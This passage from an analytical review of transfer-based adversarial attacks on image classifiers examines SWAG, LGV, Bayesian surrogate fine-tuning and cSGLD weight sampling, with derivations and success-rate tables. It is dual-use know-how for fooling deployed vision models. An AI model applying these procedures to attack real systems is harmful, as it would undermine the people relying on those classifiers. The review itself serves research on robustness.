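- **Borrowed deviations** come from a second, independently trained ResNet-50 that went through the same procedure.

The table gives success rates in percent for an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The last column is for an attack that uses the 40 checkpoints themselves.

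| Target | Average alone | Isotropic noise | Borrowed deviations | Subspace noise | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 94.3 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 63.9 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 62.1 | 70.0 | 79.1 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 61.1 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| VGG-19 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 57.4 | 65.7 | 67.8 |
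| Inception v1 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 45.4 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Inception v3 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 18.7 | 23.5 | 25.6 |
| Average | 50.3 | 55.9 | 64.6 | 70.0 | 71.0 |

Replacing the original ResNet-50 weights with the averaged weights at the centre of the Gaussian raised the average success rate on these targets from 23.1% to 50.3%, even without added noise. Gubri and colleagues link the improvement to the flatter loss around the averaged weights.

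The direction of the noise also matters. Adding isotropic noise to the averaged weights raised the success rate by 5.6 points, while adding subspace noise raised it by 19.7. Subspace noise did almost as well as the checkpoints, so new mixtures of the checkpoints' deviations from the average are nearly as useful as the checkpoints themselves. This is encouraging for SWAG, whose low-rank part produces such mixtures. However, the printed formula for subspace noise omits SWAG's division by √(K−1). Taken literally, it would put the samples about six times as far from the average as the checkpoints are. The high success rates suggest that the code included some such scaling.

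Gubri and colleagues then ranked the directions in the subspace by how much the checkpoints varied along them, and rebuilt the surrogates using only the highest-variance ones. When the target was another ResNet-50, attack success rose almost in proportion to the share of the variance they kept. When the target was Inception v3, each direction contributed about equally, regardless of its variance. DenseNet-201 and VGG-19 fell in between. Fitting the right variance in each direction therefore seems to matter mainly when the target resembles the surrogate. For a very different target, finding the right subspace may be enough.

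The deviations borrowed from a different network did better than isotropic noise on every target. They also helped when added to the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 without the extra training, but Gubri and colleagues had to halve them. At full size, they moved the weights out of the low-loss region and cut the success rate by 32.8 points on average. At half size, they beat isotropic noise by 10.0 points.

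### What the directions add beyond the variances

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that the low-rank part made little difference, but the two groups used different baselines. Li and colleagues compared the low-rank covariance with a diagonal one fitted to checkpoints, while Gubri and colleagues compared their subspace with isotropic noise. A fitted diagonal already lets some weights vary much more than others. Isotropic noise has the same variance for every weight, so the most sensitive weights limit how large it can be.

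The success of borrowed deviations suggests that these differences in scale explain part of the subspace's advantage. Two independently trained networks generally learn their features in different hidden units, so a correlation between two weights in one network should have little relevance to the other. But their layers do correspond, and training may change the weights in a given layer by similar amounts in both networks. A fitted diagonal covariance would capture those amounts without any correlations. Deviations borrowed from another network preserved about 9 points of the 15-point gap between isotropic noise and the checkpoints, and the remaining 6 may depend on correlations specific to the original network. Neither group tested this explanation, which would require comparing isotropic, diagonal and low-rank noise around the same averaged weights.

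An accurate posterior may not be what makes a good surrogate, even if the correlations do help. The 40 checkpoints together classified only 70.8% of test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the network they started from. Gubri and colleagues chose a higher learning rate than SWAG normally uses because it improved transfer, although it reduced accuracy. A distribution fitted to make good predictions would be narrower. Together with Li and colleagues' result, this suggests that an attacker gains more from a flat centre and a wide spread in tolerable directions than from matching the posterior closely.

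### Where the fit fails

A single Gaussian covers only the region around one solution, but a deep network's posterior has many modes. Gubri and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with SWAG transferred less well on ImageNet than those made with methods that collect weights from several modes. Running SWAG several times from different starting points would cover more modes. Maddox and colleagues tried this for prediction on CIFAR-100, where combining three SWAG fits lowered the test loss from 0.660 to 0.618. Gubri and colleagues also suggest multiple runs for attacks, but each run needs its own trained network.

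The fitted covariance also depends on the learning rate. A higher rate moves the weights further between checkpoints, so SWAG fits a wider distribution even though the data and the posterior are the same. Since the theoretically optimal rate is impractical, Maddox and colleagues recommend choosing the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out images. That may be the wrong criterion for an attacker, because the less accurate checkpoints in *LGV* transferred well. An attacker could instead tune the learning rate, or a scale factor like Li and colleagues' 1.5, for attack success on stand-in targets.

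Most downloadable models come as a single set of weights. Li and colleagues point out that SWAG could use the checkpoints from a model's original training if its owner had saved them often enough and released them, but owners rarely do this. Such checkpoints might not be much use anyway. The ResNet-50s in *LGV* finished their original training at a learning rate of 0.00001, so their last checkpoints would have been almost identical. In practice, the attacker has to do the extra training, which requires labelled images and computation.

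## Fine-tuning a pretrained surrogate for weight sampling

An attacker who can do extra training can go beyond collecting checkpoints and optimize directly for weights that still classify well after random noise is added to them. This should make the noisy copies better surrogates. Li and colleagues derive an objective for this from the Bayesian formulation. They fine-tune a pretrained network for ten epochs and attack noisy copies of the result.

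### From the average loss to one worst-case step

Let ŵ be the centre of an isotropic Gaussian over weights. Training moves the centre and leaves σ fixed. Li and colleagues start by looking for the centre that gives the correct labels the highest probability, averaged over the noise:

$$\max_{\hat w} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\,p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\,\big]$$

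They then replace the probability with the loss, and the expectation with M random draws:

$$\min_{\hat w} \; \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(x_i, y_i, \hat w + \Delta w_j), \qquad \Delta w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Replacing probability with loss can change what an attack does, but it is safer in training. Cross-entropy, −ln p, is never smaller than 1 − p, so a low mean loss guarantees that the noisy copies give little probability to wrong labels on average. Training on this objective with weight decay is also a form of variational inference, because the KL term for a Gaussian of fixed width reduces to a penalty on the squared length of ŵ, which is the penalty weight decay applies.

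The next step leaves that framework. Li and colleagues consider the average over draws too expensive to compute, so they train against the single worst weight change in a region where the noise has high probability density:

$$\min_{\hat w} \; \max_{\Delta w} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i, \hat w + \Delta w) \qquad \text{subject to } q(\Delta w) \ge c$$

Here q is the density of the noise and c is a threshold. The density of an isotropic Gaussian depends only on the distance from its centre, so the region is a ball. With p again for the number of weights, its radius is

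$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/c) - p\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)}$$

From here on, λ means this radius and not the weight decay.

Finding the worst point in the ball exactly is not feasible for a deep network. Li and colleagues therefore treat the loss as linear inside it. Writing L̄ for the mean training loss,

$$\bar L(\hat w + \Delta w) \approx \bar L(\hat w) + \Delta w^\top \nabla \bar L(\hat w)$$

Of all changes no longer than λ, the one that points along the gradient raises this expression most:

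$$\Delta w^* = \lambda\,\frac{\nabla \bar L(\hat w)}{\|\nabla \bar L(\hat w)\|}$$

Putting Δw* back into the linear expression removes the inner maximization and leaves

$$\min_{\hat w} \; \bar L(\hat w) + \lambda\,\|\nabla \bar L(\hat w)\|$$

So the fine-tuning minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. To follow this objective downhill, training needs the gradient of the penalty, which works out as HΔw*, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. H is far too large to compute, but its product with one vector is cheap to estimate from the difference between two gradients:

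$$H\Delta w^* \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\nabla \bar L(\hat w + \gamma\Delta w^*) - \nabla \bar L(\hat w)\Big)$$

with γ a small positive number.

Saving computation is a weak argument for the worst-case step. Training already uses random batches of images, so it could also draw one new noise vector per batch. That would give the correct gradient on average and take one gradient computation per update instead of the two needed for the worst-case step. A single random draw may make training noisier, but Li and colleagues report no comparison with this simpler procedure.

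### Which way the bound runs

Li and colleagues justify the worst-case step by stating that the worst-case loss bounds the objective "from below", but the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average over the ball. If three weight settings in the ball have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, their average is 0.4 and the worst is 0.7. Minimization needs an upper bound, because lowering it forces the average down too. "From below" would be right for the original objective, where the worst weights give the lowest probability. But Li and colleagues repeat the phrase in their follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, with explicit reference to the averaged loss.

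*SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (Möllenhoff and Khan, 2023) confirms the direction of the bound with a related derivation. It studies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that also lowers the worst loss in a small ball around the weights. The paper derives SAM from a Bayesian objective by replacing the expected negative loss with a convex lower bound, which is equivalent to replacing the expected loss with an upper bound.

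Even with its direction corrected, the bound covers only noise inside the ball, and a draw outside it can have a higher loss than any point within. The linear approximation weakens the guarantee further, since the true worst point may lie in another direction and have a higher loss than the formula predicts.

### The update in practice

Li and colleagues set γ to 0.1 divided by the length of Δw*. The second gradient therefore always comes from weights exactly 0.1 away from ŵ, whatever the value of λ. One training update on ImageNet, where λ is 1, goes as follows:

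1. Compute the loss gradient with respect to the weights, g₀, on a batch of images.
2. Move the weights a distance of 0.1 along g₀.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new position. Call it g₁.
4. Restore the weights and update them with the combined gradient.

With λ = 1, γ is 0.1 and the combined gradient is

$$g_0 + \frac{1}{0.1}(g_1 - g_0) = 10\,g_1 - 9\,g_0$$

The update thus measures how the gradient changes over a distance of 0.1 and extrapolates that change to a distance of 1. For a general λ it is 10λg₁ + (1 − 10λ)g₀:

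| λ | Combined gradient | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | g₁ | Same as SAM with a radius of 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 2g₁ − g₀ | CIFAR-10, with SWAG |
| 1 | 10g₁ − 9g₀ | ImageNet |
| 2 | 20g₁ − 19g₀ | CIFAR-10, without SWAG |

Such large coefficients make it important to compute both gradients on the same batch. If they came from independent batches with equal sampling variance, the variance of 10g₁ − 9g₀ would be 100 + 81 = 181 times that of a single gradient. On the same batch, most of the sampling error is common to both gradients and cancels.

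A loss with two weights shows how the penalty leads to flatter regions. Take

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - w_2)\,w_1^2$$

This is a valley with its floor along w₁ = 0, and its walls become less steep as w₂ grows. Random batches keep a network slightly off the floor, so suppose that it sits at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0. The plain gradient there is (1.0, −0.005). A move of 0.1 along it leads to w₁ = 0.2, where the gradient is (2.0, −0.02), and the combined gradient is

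$$10\,(2.0,\, -0.02) - 9\,(1.0,\, -0.005) = (11.0,\, -0.155)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so both versions increase w₂ and flatten the valley, but the combined gradient does so 31 times as strongly. With the exact Hessian product, the factor would be 21. The finite difference overshoots because its step of 0.1 is as large as the distance to the floor. The pull towards the floor also becomes 11 times as strong, so adding the penalty acts partly like raising the learning rate.

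### A radius of 1 and noise of length 10 or 45

To represent the noise used in the attack, the ball must contain a good share of the draws. Nearly every draw has a length close to σ√p, so the radius would have to be about that large. Li and colleagues chose far smaller radii. The table gives the typical length of the isotropic noise at attack time, assuming the ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights.

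| Surrogate | σ | Noise length | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, without SWAG | 0.009 | 45 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with SWAG | 0.002 | 10 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without SWAG | 0.009 | 30 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with SWAG | 0.002 | 7 | 0.2 |

In the SWAG rows, the fitted covariance adds further noise, so the true gap is wider. For the ResNet-50 with σ = 0.002, the chance that a draw of isotropic noise lands within a distance of 1 is about one in 10^20,000,000. The points in that ball have the highest density, as the constraint requires, but in 25 million dimensions the ball has so little volume that it contains almost none of the probability.

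The radius λ does not follow σ from one row to the next either. On ImageNet, σ falls from 0.009 to 0.002 while λ stays at 1. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues say that they compute λ from the Gaussian quantile function. With their σ of 0.006, every quantile from 1% to 99% would give a radius of 30.3, yet they set λ to 1. In practice, they tune λ by hand. They tried nine values between 0 and 2 on ImageNet and found that transfer improved as λ grew, then dropped sharply when it became too large.

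The comparison reverses along a single direction, because isotropic noise moves the weights by only about σ along any fixed direction, including that of the loss gradient. A step of 1 along the gradient is 111 standard deviations of the noise at σ = 0.009 and 500 at σ = 0.002. Fine-tuning therefore protects the network against a short move along the gradient, whereas the attack moves the weights a long way in a random direction.

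A short worst-case step can still raise the loss as much as a long random one. Suppose the loss is at its minimum, curves equally in k directions and is flat in all the others. Random noise then raises it by an average of ½hkσ², where h is the curvature, and the worst step of length λ raises it by ½hλ². The two are equal when λ = σ√k. With λ = 1, this requires about 12,000 curved directions out of 25 million for σ = 0.009, and 250,000 for σ = 0.002. So λ = 1 may be reasonable, but because of the particular network's curvature rather than the shape of the Gaussian.

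This leaves little of the Bayesian interpretation of the fine-tuning. The averaged objective would have fitted the centre of an approximate posterior, although the attacker would have chosen its width. Training with a hand-tuned λ instead finds weights around which the loss is flatter, and the attack then adds noise of a separately tuned size. Fine-tuning does improve the noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.009, it raised the accuracy of the worst of 100 copies by 1.3 points, to 91.91%, and that of the central network by 1.0 point, to 92.65%. Li and colleagues suggest that better copies could explain the better transfer, but an accuracy gain of about one point seems too small to explain the whole increase in attack success, which was more than 20 points.

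### What each part adds

The table shows how the average success rate, in percent, rose as Li and colleagues added each part of the method. The surrogates and targets are the same as in their weight-noise experiments, with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. All ten ImageNet targets are convolutional.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, I-FGSM | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, I-FGSM |
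|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 30.51 | 43.06 | 27.12 | 27.69 |
| Weight noise only | 36.22 | 57.36 | 40.16 | 51.06 |
| Fine-tuned, with weight noise | 47.00 | 78.98 | 56.98 | 81.43 |
| Fine-tuned, with weight noise and SWAG | 50.74 | 83.38 | 62.44 | 91.33 |

Fine-tuning produced the largest gain in every column. It added 21.6 points to I-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 30.4 on ImageNet. A single FGSM step on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 transferred better than fifty I-FGSM steps on noisy copies of the original model.

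The extra steps of I-FGSM also helped more as the surrogate improved. On ImageNet, I-FGSM's lead over FGSM grew from 11 points with noise alone to 24.5 after fine-tuning and 28.9 with the full method.

The gains differed between easy and hard targets, which the averages do not show. On VGG-19, fine-tuning had already raised success to 93.5%, so SWAG could add only 4.3 points. On Inception v3, the hardest target for the fine-tuned surrogate, SWAG added 22.2 points, raising success from 51.0% to 73.2%. On CIFAR-10, PyramidNet was still the hardest target, with success of 41.5% after fine-tuning and 48.9% with SWAG.

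### How much of the gain belongs to SWAG

The last row of the table combines the effect of SWAG with those of a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.001, averaged weights as the centre and less isotropic noise. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also cut λ from 2 to 0.2. They kept λ the same on ImageNet, but the 9.9-point gain there is still the combined effect of several changes.

The learning rate could easily matter by itself, since the same high rate improved transfer in *LGV* without any worst-case penalty. Li and colleagues don't report a run at 0.05 without SWAG or one at 0.001 with SWAG, either of which would separate the two effects.

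Li and colleagues come closer in their follow-up, where they report a single learning rate, 0.05, for all their fine-tuning. On a new set of ten ImageNet targets, with noise on the input images as well as on the weights, replacing isotropic weight noise with SWAG raised the average success rate from 65.5% to 75.2%. They interpret such gains as a sign that the fitted Gaussian better matches the distribution of the targets' weights. But SWAG also centres the Gaussian on averaged weights, and averaging alone more than doubled the success rate in the *LGV* experiments. The gain of almost 10 points is therefore the combined effect of the averaging and the fitted variances.

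### Comparison with earlier attacks

The full method reached 91.33% on ImageNet, 19.05 points above LGV (72.28%), the best earlier attack that Li and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, the lead was only 4.2 points (83.38% to 79.17%), and the fine-tuned surrogate without SWAG was level with LGV.

LGV was the only earlier method in the comparison that also trains the surrogate further. The others work on a pretrained network as it is, so an attacker without training data can use them. Weight noise without fine-tuning scored 51.06% on ImageNet, below LinBP (52.65%), which makes the gradient computation more linear, and ILA++ (62.89%), which enlarges the change in an intermediate layer. Both also beat it on CIFAR-10. The large lead over these methods therefore depends on fine-tuning.

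Part of the lead over LGV may come from how many gradients each attack computes. LGV uses one checkpoint per step by default, but Li and colleagues gave it five in the follow-up because this improves its results. On the four target architectures that appear in both papers (VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121), the 2023 method led LGV by an average of 15.7 points in the first paper and 11.3 in the follow-up. The trained targets and the test images also changed, so the extra checkpoints may not explain the whole drop.

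Li and colleagues also tested ensembles of ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. Attacking all four together succeeded 46.58% of the time against seven other networks, and a version that reduces the variance between their gradients reached 57.52%. The single fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 92.21%. None of the four ensemble members had been fine-tuned in the same way, so the gap reflects the fine-tuning as well as the weight sampling. Applying their method to a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet together raised the rate only to between 93.1% and 93.7%, though there was little room left for improvement.

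Li and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned ResNet-50 with cSGLD at a budget of 4/255, using the cSGLD success rates from Gubri and colleagues' paper. The fine-tuned model did better on every target, with 77.9% against 65.1% on ResNeXt-50 and 61.2% against 31.1% on EfficientNet-B0. These margins are approximate because the two groups did not attack the same trained copies of the networks under the same set-up. The ResNet-50 result, 97.1% against 78.7%, is probably the least comparable. In Li and colleagues' other experiments, plain I-FGSM fools the ResNet-50 target every time, which suggests that they started fine-tuning from that same network.

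### Randomizing the input as well

The follow-up adds random noise to the image in addition to the weights. Li and colleagues give two reasons. Different networks preprocess images differently, so the same photograph reaches them as slightly different inputs. And an attack on a different network would have built up a different perturbation by any given step. Each step of their attack uses the average loss over M weight samples and S noisy inputs:

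$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S} L(x + \delta + e_k,\, y,\, w_j), \qquad w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I), \quad e_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The attack uses the input noise e only to compute the gradient and leaves it out of the final adversarial example, so the noise can exceed the attack's perturbation budget. Without fine-tuning, Li and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to 0.05 on the 0–1 pixel scale, while the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

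Without fine-tuning, this gave the 17.05-point gain over weight noise alone described earlier, for an average success rate of 45.09%. Li and colleagues set M and S to 5, so averaging over every pair takes 25 gradients per step, or 1,250 for a fifty-step attack. They found that larger values of M and S improve transfer, so some of the gain probably comes from averaging over more gradients. An attack with no weight noise that varies the input much more simply, by randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, did almost as well, at 44.47%.

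Fitting the input noise to data made a larger difference. I-FGSM produces a sequence of perturbations on its way to the final one. Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian to these perturbations, as SWAG does to training checkpoints, and draw the input noise from it. This raised the success rate from 45.09% to 56.39% and, unlike SWAG for weights, required no training. The result is slightly higher than the 56.06% that their fine-tuned 2023 method achieved on the same targets. The fine-tuned surrogate did better on the five convolutional targets, averaging 85.8% against 80.2%, and worse on the other five, averaging 26.3% against 32.6%.

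### A second penalty, on the input gradient

Li and colleagues also extend the fine-tuning. They now look for weights that keep the loss low under the worst combination of a weight change and a change to each training image, within separate radii λ and λₑ. The same linear approximation gives each image its own worst change, along the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels:

$$e_i^* = \lambda_e\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x_i, y_i, \hat w)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_i, y_i, \hat w)\|}$$

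Substituting both worst changes, as before, turns the objective into

$$\min_{\hat w} \; \bar L(\hat w) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_w \bar L(\hat w)\| + \frac{\lambda_e}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\nabla_x L(x_i, y_i, \hat w)\|$$

The new penalty discourages the network from reacting strongly to tiny changes in the pixels. Its gradient contains a second Hessian term, which multiplies eᵢ* by the matrix of mixed derivatives, one with respect to a weight and one with respect to a pixel. This matrix describes how the weight gradient changes as the image changes, so another finite difference can estimate the product. With both radii at 1 and γ at 0.1, as on ImageNet, the combined gradient is

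$$g_0 + 10\,(g_w - g_0) + 10\,(g_x - g_0) = 10\,g_w + 10\,g_x - 19\,g_0$$

Here g_w is computed with the weights moved by 0.1, and g_x with each image moved by 0.1. Each update now takes three weight gradients.

Li and colleagues varied the two radii separately, which shows what each penalty contributes. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on the follow-up's ten ImageNet targets. For each pair of radii, they tuned the remaining settings on 500 other images.

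| λ (weights) | λₑ = 0 | λₑ = 0.5 | λₑ = 1 | λₑ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.66 | 71.22 | 74.33 | 66.00 |
| 0.5 | 54.24 | 73.78 | 75.60 | 67.51 |
| 1 | 55.58 | 72.81 | 75.20 | 65.84 |
| 2 | 51.67 | 66.02 | 70.78 | Training failed to converge |

Fine-tuning with neither penalty (the upper left entry) had a success rate of 47.66%. This is close to the 45.20% that LGV achieved on the same targets, which makes sense, since both use ordinary fine-tuning at a high learning rate. Adding the weight penalty from Li and colleagues' 2023 worst-case derivation raised the success rate by 7.9 points. Ordinary fine-tuning combined with sampling therefore provided most of the improvement over plain I-FGSM's 20.47% on these targets.

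The input penalty has a much larger effect. By itself it raised the success rate from 47.66% to 74.33%, and adding the weight penalty at a radius of 1 then raised it by only 0.9 points. Li and colleagues note that lowering the loss on perturbed inputs resembles adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. The strongest surrogate in the follow-up therefore gains more from a mild form of adversarial training than from preparing its weights for noise. The attack's input noise is also closer in scale to the input penalty's radius of 1. At the standard deviation of 0.01 that Li and colleagues use after fine-tuning, the noise has a typical length of about 3.9 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

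Making the surrogate more resistant helps only up to a point. Raising λₑ from 1 to 5 lowered attack success on these ordinarily trained targets by 8 to 9 points.

### Which targets the second 19-point gain covers

The follow-up reports that the extended method averages 75.20% on ImageNet, 19.14 points above the 2023 method's 56.06%. The 2023 method's own lead over LGV was similar, at 19.05 points, but was averaged over different networks. All ten targets in 2023 were convolutional, while the follow-up uses five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention. This change explains why the 2023 method's average drops from 91.33% in the 2023 paper to 56.06% in the follow-up. On the four architectures common to both papers, its average was slightly higher in the follow-up, at 94.1% compared with 91.5%.

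Splitting the new targets by type shows where the gain lies:

| Targets | 2023 method | With input noise and input penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 convolutional | 85.8 | 91.6 | 5.7 |
| 4 transformers and MLP-Mixer | 26.3 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| All 10 | 56.1 | 75.2 | 19.1 |

About 85% of the improvement comes from the five non-convolutional targets. The 2023 method already succeeded more than 96% of the time on three of the convolutional targets, so there was little room for improvement on those.

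Random resizing and padding can provide some of the improvement without the new fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues added them to the 2023 method, its average on the same ten targets rose from 56.06% to 70.19%. The extended method reached 78.73% with the same addition, so its lead shrank from 19.1 points to 8.5.

On CIFAR-10, the extended method gained only 2.08 points over the 2023 method, from 83.44% to 85.52%. Li and colleagues used a λₑ of 0.01 there, a hundredth of the ImageNet value, so the penalty that produced most of the ImageNet gain was much weaker. The CIFAR-10 targets are also all convolutional, and the ImageNet gain was small on convolutional targets too.

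## Drawing weights from several regions in one training run

SWAG and Bayesian fine-tuning both sample weights around a single solution. An attacker can also collect weights from several solutions in one training run by repeatedly raising the learning rate until the network leaves the region where it has settled. Gubri and colleagues built their main attack on cSGLD, a training procedure that does this. It combines a cyclical learning rate with Langevin dynamics, which samples from a posterior by adding noise to gradient steps.

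### Langevin dynamics

Ordinary training moves the weights downhill until they settle near the bottom of a low-loss region. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every step, so the weights never settle. If the noise has the right size, the share of time they spend at each setting approaches that setting's posterior probability. Define

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

Up to a constant, this is the usual training loss with weight decay, multiplied by the number of training images N. Each step is then

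$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta_k \nabla U(w_k) + \sqrt{2\eta_k}\;\xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh noise vector.

A model with one weight shows why the noise has this size. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so that U(w) = w²/2 and the gradient is w. If the weight currently has variance v, one step changes the variance to (1 − η)²v + 2η. The gradient pulls the weight towards zero, the noise pushes it away, and the two balance when

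$$v = \frac{1}{1 - \eta/2}$$

With a step size of 0.01, the variance is 1.005, almost exactly the posterior variance of 1. A step size of 1 gives a variance of 2.

Computing ∇U exactly requires a pass over the whole training set at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, estimated it from a small random batch instead. The batch introduces an error that shrinks in proportion to η, while the added noise shrinks only in proportion to √η. Cutting the step size by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the batch error by a factor of 100 but the added noise by a factor of only 10. Once the steps are small enough, the batch error is negligible compared with the added noise, and the procedure samples approximately from the posterior.

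Small steps also make the weights move slowly. Welling and Teh demonstrated the method on a posterior with two parameters and two modes, and mapped it accurately with 10,000 passes over 100 data points. That many passes over ImageNet would take too much computation, and in a much shorter run the weights are likely to stay in the first mode they reach.

### Restarting the learning rate

cSGLD comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*. They divide a run of K steps into M cycles of C = K/M steps each. Within each cycle, the step size falls along a cosine curve from η₀ almost to zero, and then it jumps back up:

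$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(k-1,\, C)}{C}\right) + 1\right]$$

Each cycle has two phases:

1. In the exploration phase, the step size is large and training adds no noise. The large steps carry the weights out of the current mode and towards another.
2. In the sampling phase, the step size is small. Training adds Langevin noise and saves weight samples at regular intervals.

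The learning rate, not the noise, moves the network between modes. Zhang and colleagues choose a cycle just long enough for ordinary training to come close to a mode. For CIFAR-10 that was 50 epochs, after which a network trained in the ordinary way misclassified about 5% of test images.

The first test of the procedure used an artificial distribution with 25 separate peaks. In 50,000 steps, ordinary stochastic Langevin dynamics covered an average of 1.8 peaks, and the cyclical version, cSGLD, covered 6.7. The second test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, for four cycles with three samples each. The twelve samples formed four clusters in weight space, while those from the non-cyclical version formed one. Test error also rose sharply along the straight line between samples from neighbouring cycles, as it would if a ridge of high loss separated them.

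### How far the samples follow the posterior

cSGLD has a better Bayesian pedigree than isotropic noise, but in practice it departs from the posterior in several ways. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of averages over its samples. The bias term is of order 1/(η₀K) + η₀, and its second part does not shrink however long the run, because every cycle returns to the step size η₀. The proof also leaves out the exploration phase. The samples don't reflect the relative probabilities of the modes either. In principle, each cycle's samples should count in proportion to the probability of their region. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to estimate these proportions, but found the samples' likelihoods so similar that equal weights would do. The attack uses equal weights too.

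The largest departure is in the noise. In their main experiments on neural networks, Zhang and colleagues sample from a distribution proportional to exp(−U/T) with a temperature T of about 0.0045. This multiplies the noise by √T, making it 15 times smaller than the formula above requires. It also raises the posterior to the power of about 222, as if every training image had appeared 222 times. They tried several temperatures and got the best predictions at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, both of which add less noise than the true posterior requires. They suspect the networks have more capacity than a correctly specified model would.

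Because cSGLD adds so little noise, it is close to a snapshot ensemble, which adds none. On CIFAR-10, averaging the samples' predictions gave a test error of 4.29% for cSGLD and 4.46% for the snapshot ensemble, compared with 5.29% for one ordinary network. Even the small difference between the two ensembles may not come from the noise, because cSGLD used three samples per cycle and the snapshot ensemble used one. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore seems to come from the restarts.

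### Settings for the attack

Gubri and colleagues used these settings when the target had the same architecture as the surrogate:

| | ImageNet (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10 (PreResNet-110) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 5 | 6 |
| Epochs per cycle | 45 | 50 |
| Epochs in total | 225 | 300 |
| Learning rate at the start of a cycle | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Final epochs of each cycle with noise | 3 | 5 |
| Samples per cycle | 3 | 5 |
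| Samples in total | 15 | 30 |

Training saves one sample at the end of each noisy epoch. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate has already fallen from 0.5 to about 0.012 when the first noisy epoch begins. If Gubri and colleagues kept the temperature of 0.0045, the noise added to each weight over all five epochs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0017, about a seventh of that of the plain noise that worked best for Li and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network. Samples from one cycle would then differ mainly because training was still changing the weights.

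The noise adds less than 0.02% to the computation of an epoch. The samples are checkpoints from training, so their stored batch-normalization averages already roughly fit their weights, unlike those of noisy copies of a finished network.

The argument for posterior sampling assumes that the attacker knows the target's weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the target used a weight decay of 0.0001, but the PreResNet-110 surrogate used 0.0003, which implies a prior with a third of the variance. Its adversarial examples still transferred well, so the priors do not need to match exactly.

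### The attack, step by step

The attack on a single image works as follows:

1. For each surrogate architecture, put the weight samples in random order.
2. At each step, take the next sample of each architecture, returning to the first when the list runs out.
3. Compute one gradient per architecture and average them.
4. Move the image by the step size α, then clip it back inside the budget and the valid range of pixel values.

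With A architectures and S samples of each, the L-infinity version is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} \nabla_x L\big(x_t,\, y,\, w^{a}_{t \bmod S}\big)\right)\right)$$

When the attacker knows the target's architecture, A is 1. With 15 ImageNet samples, the attack uses each one in three or four of the fifty steps. Going through the list in order ensures that every sample contributes, whereas drawing one of the 30 CIFAR-10 samples at random for each step would miss five or six on average.

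Shuffling keeps samples from the same mode apart. Without it, the CIFAR-10 attack would take five steps in a row on samples from one cycle. Each step is a tenth of the perturbation budget, so those five steps could move a pixel by half the budget in a direction that suits only one mode.

The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of I-FGSM against a separately trained network of the same architecture.

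| Surrogate | ImageNet, L-infinity | ImageNet, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 57.8 | 65.0 | 77.6 | 43.2 |
| cSGLD | 90.8 | 94.4 | 92.7 | 92.4 |

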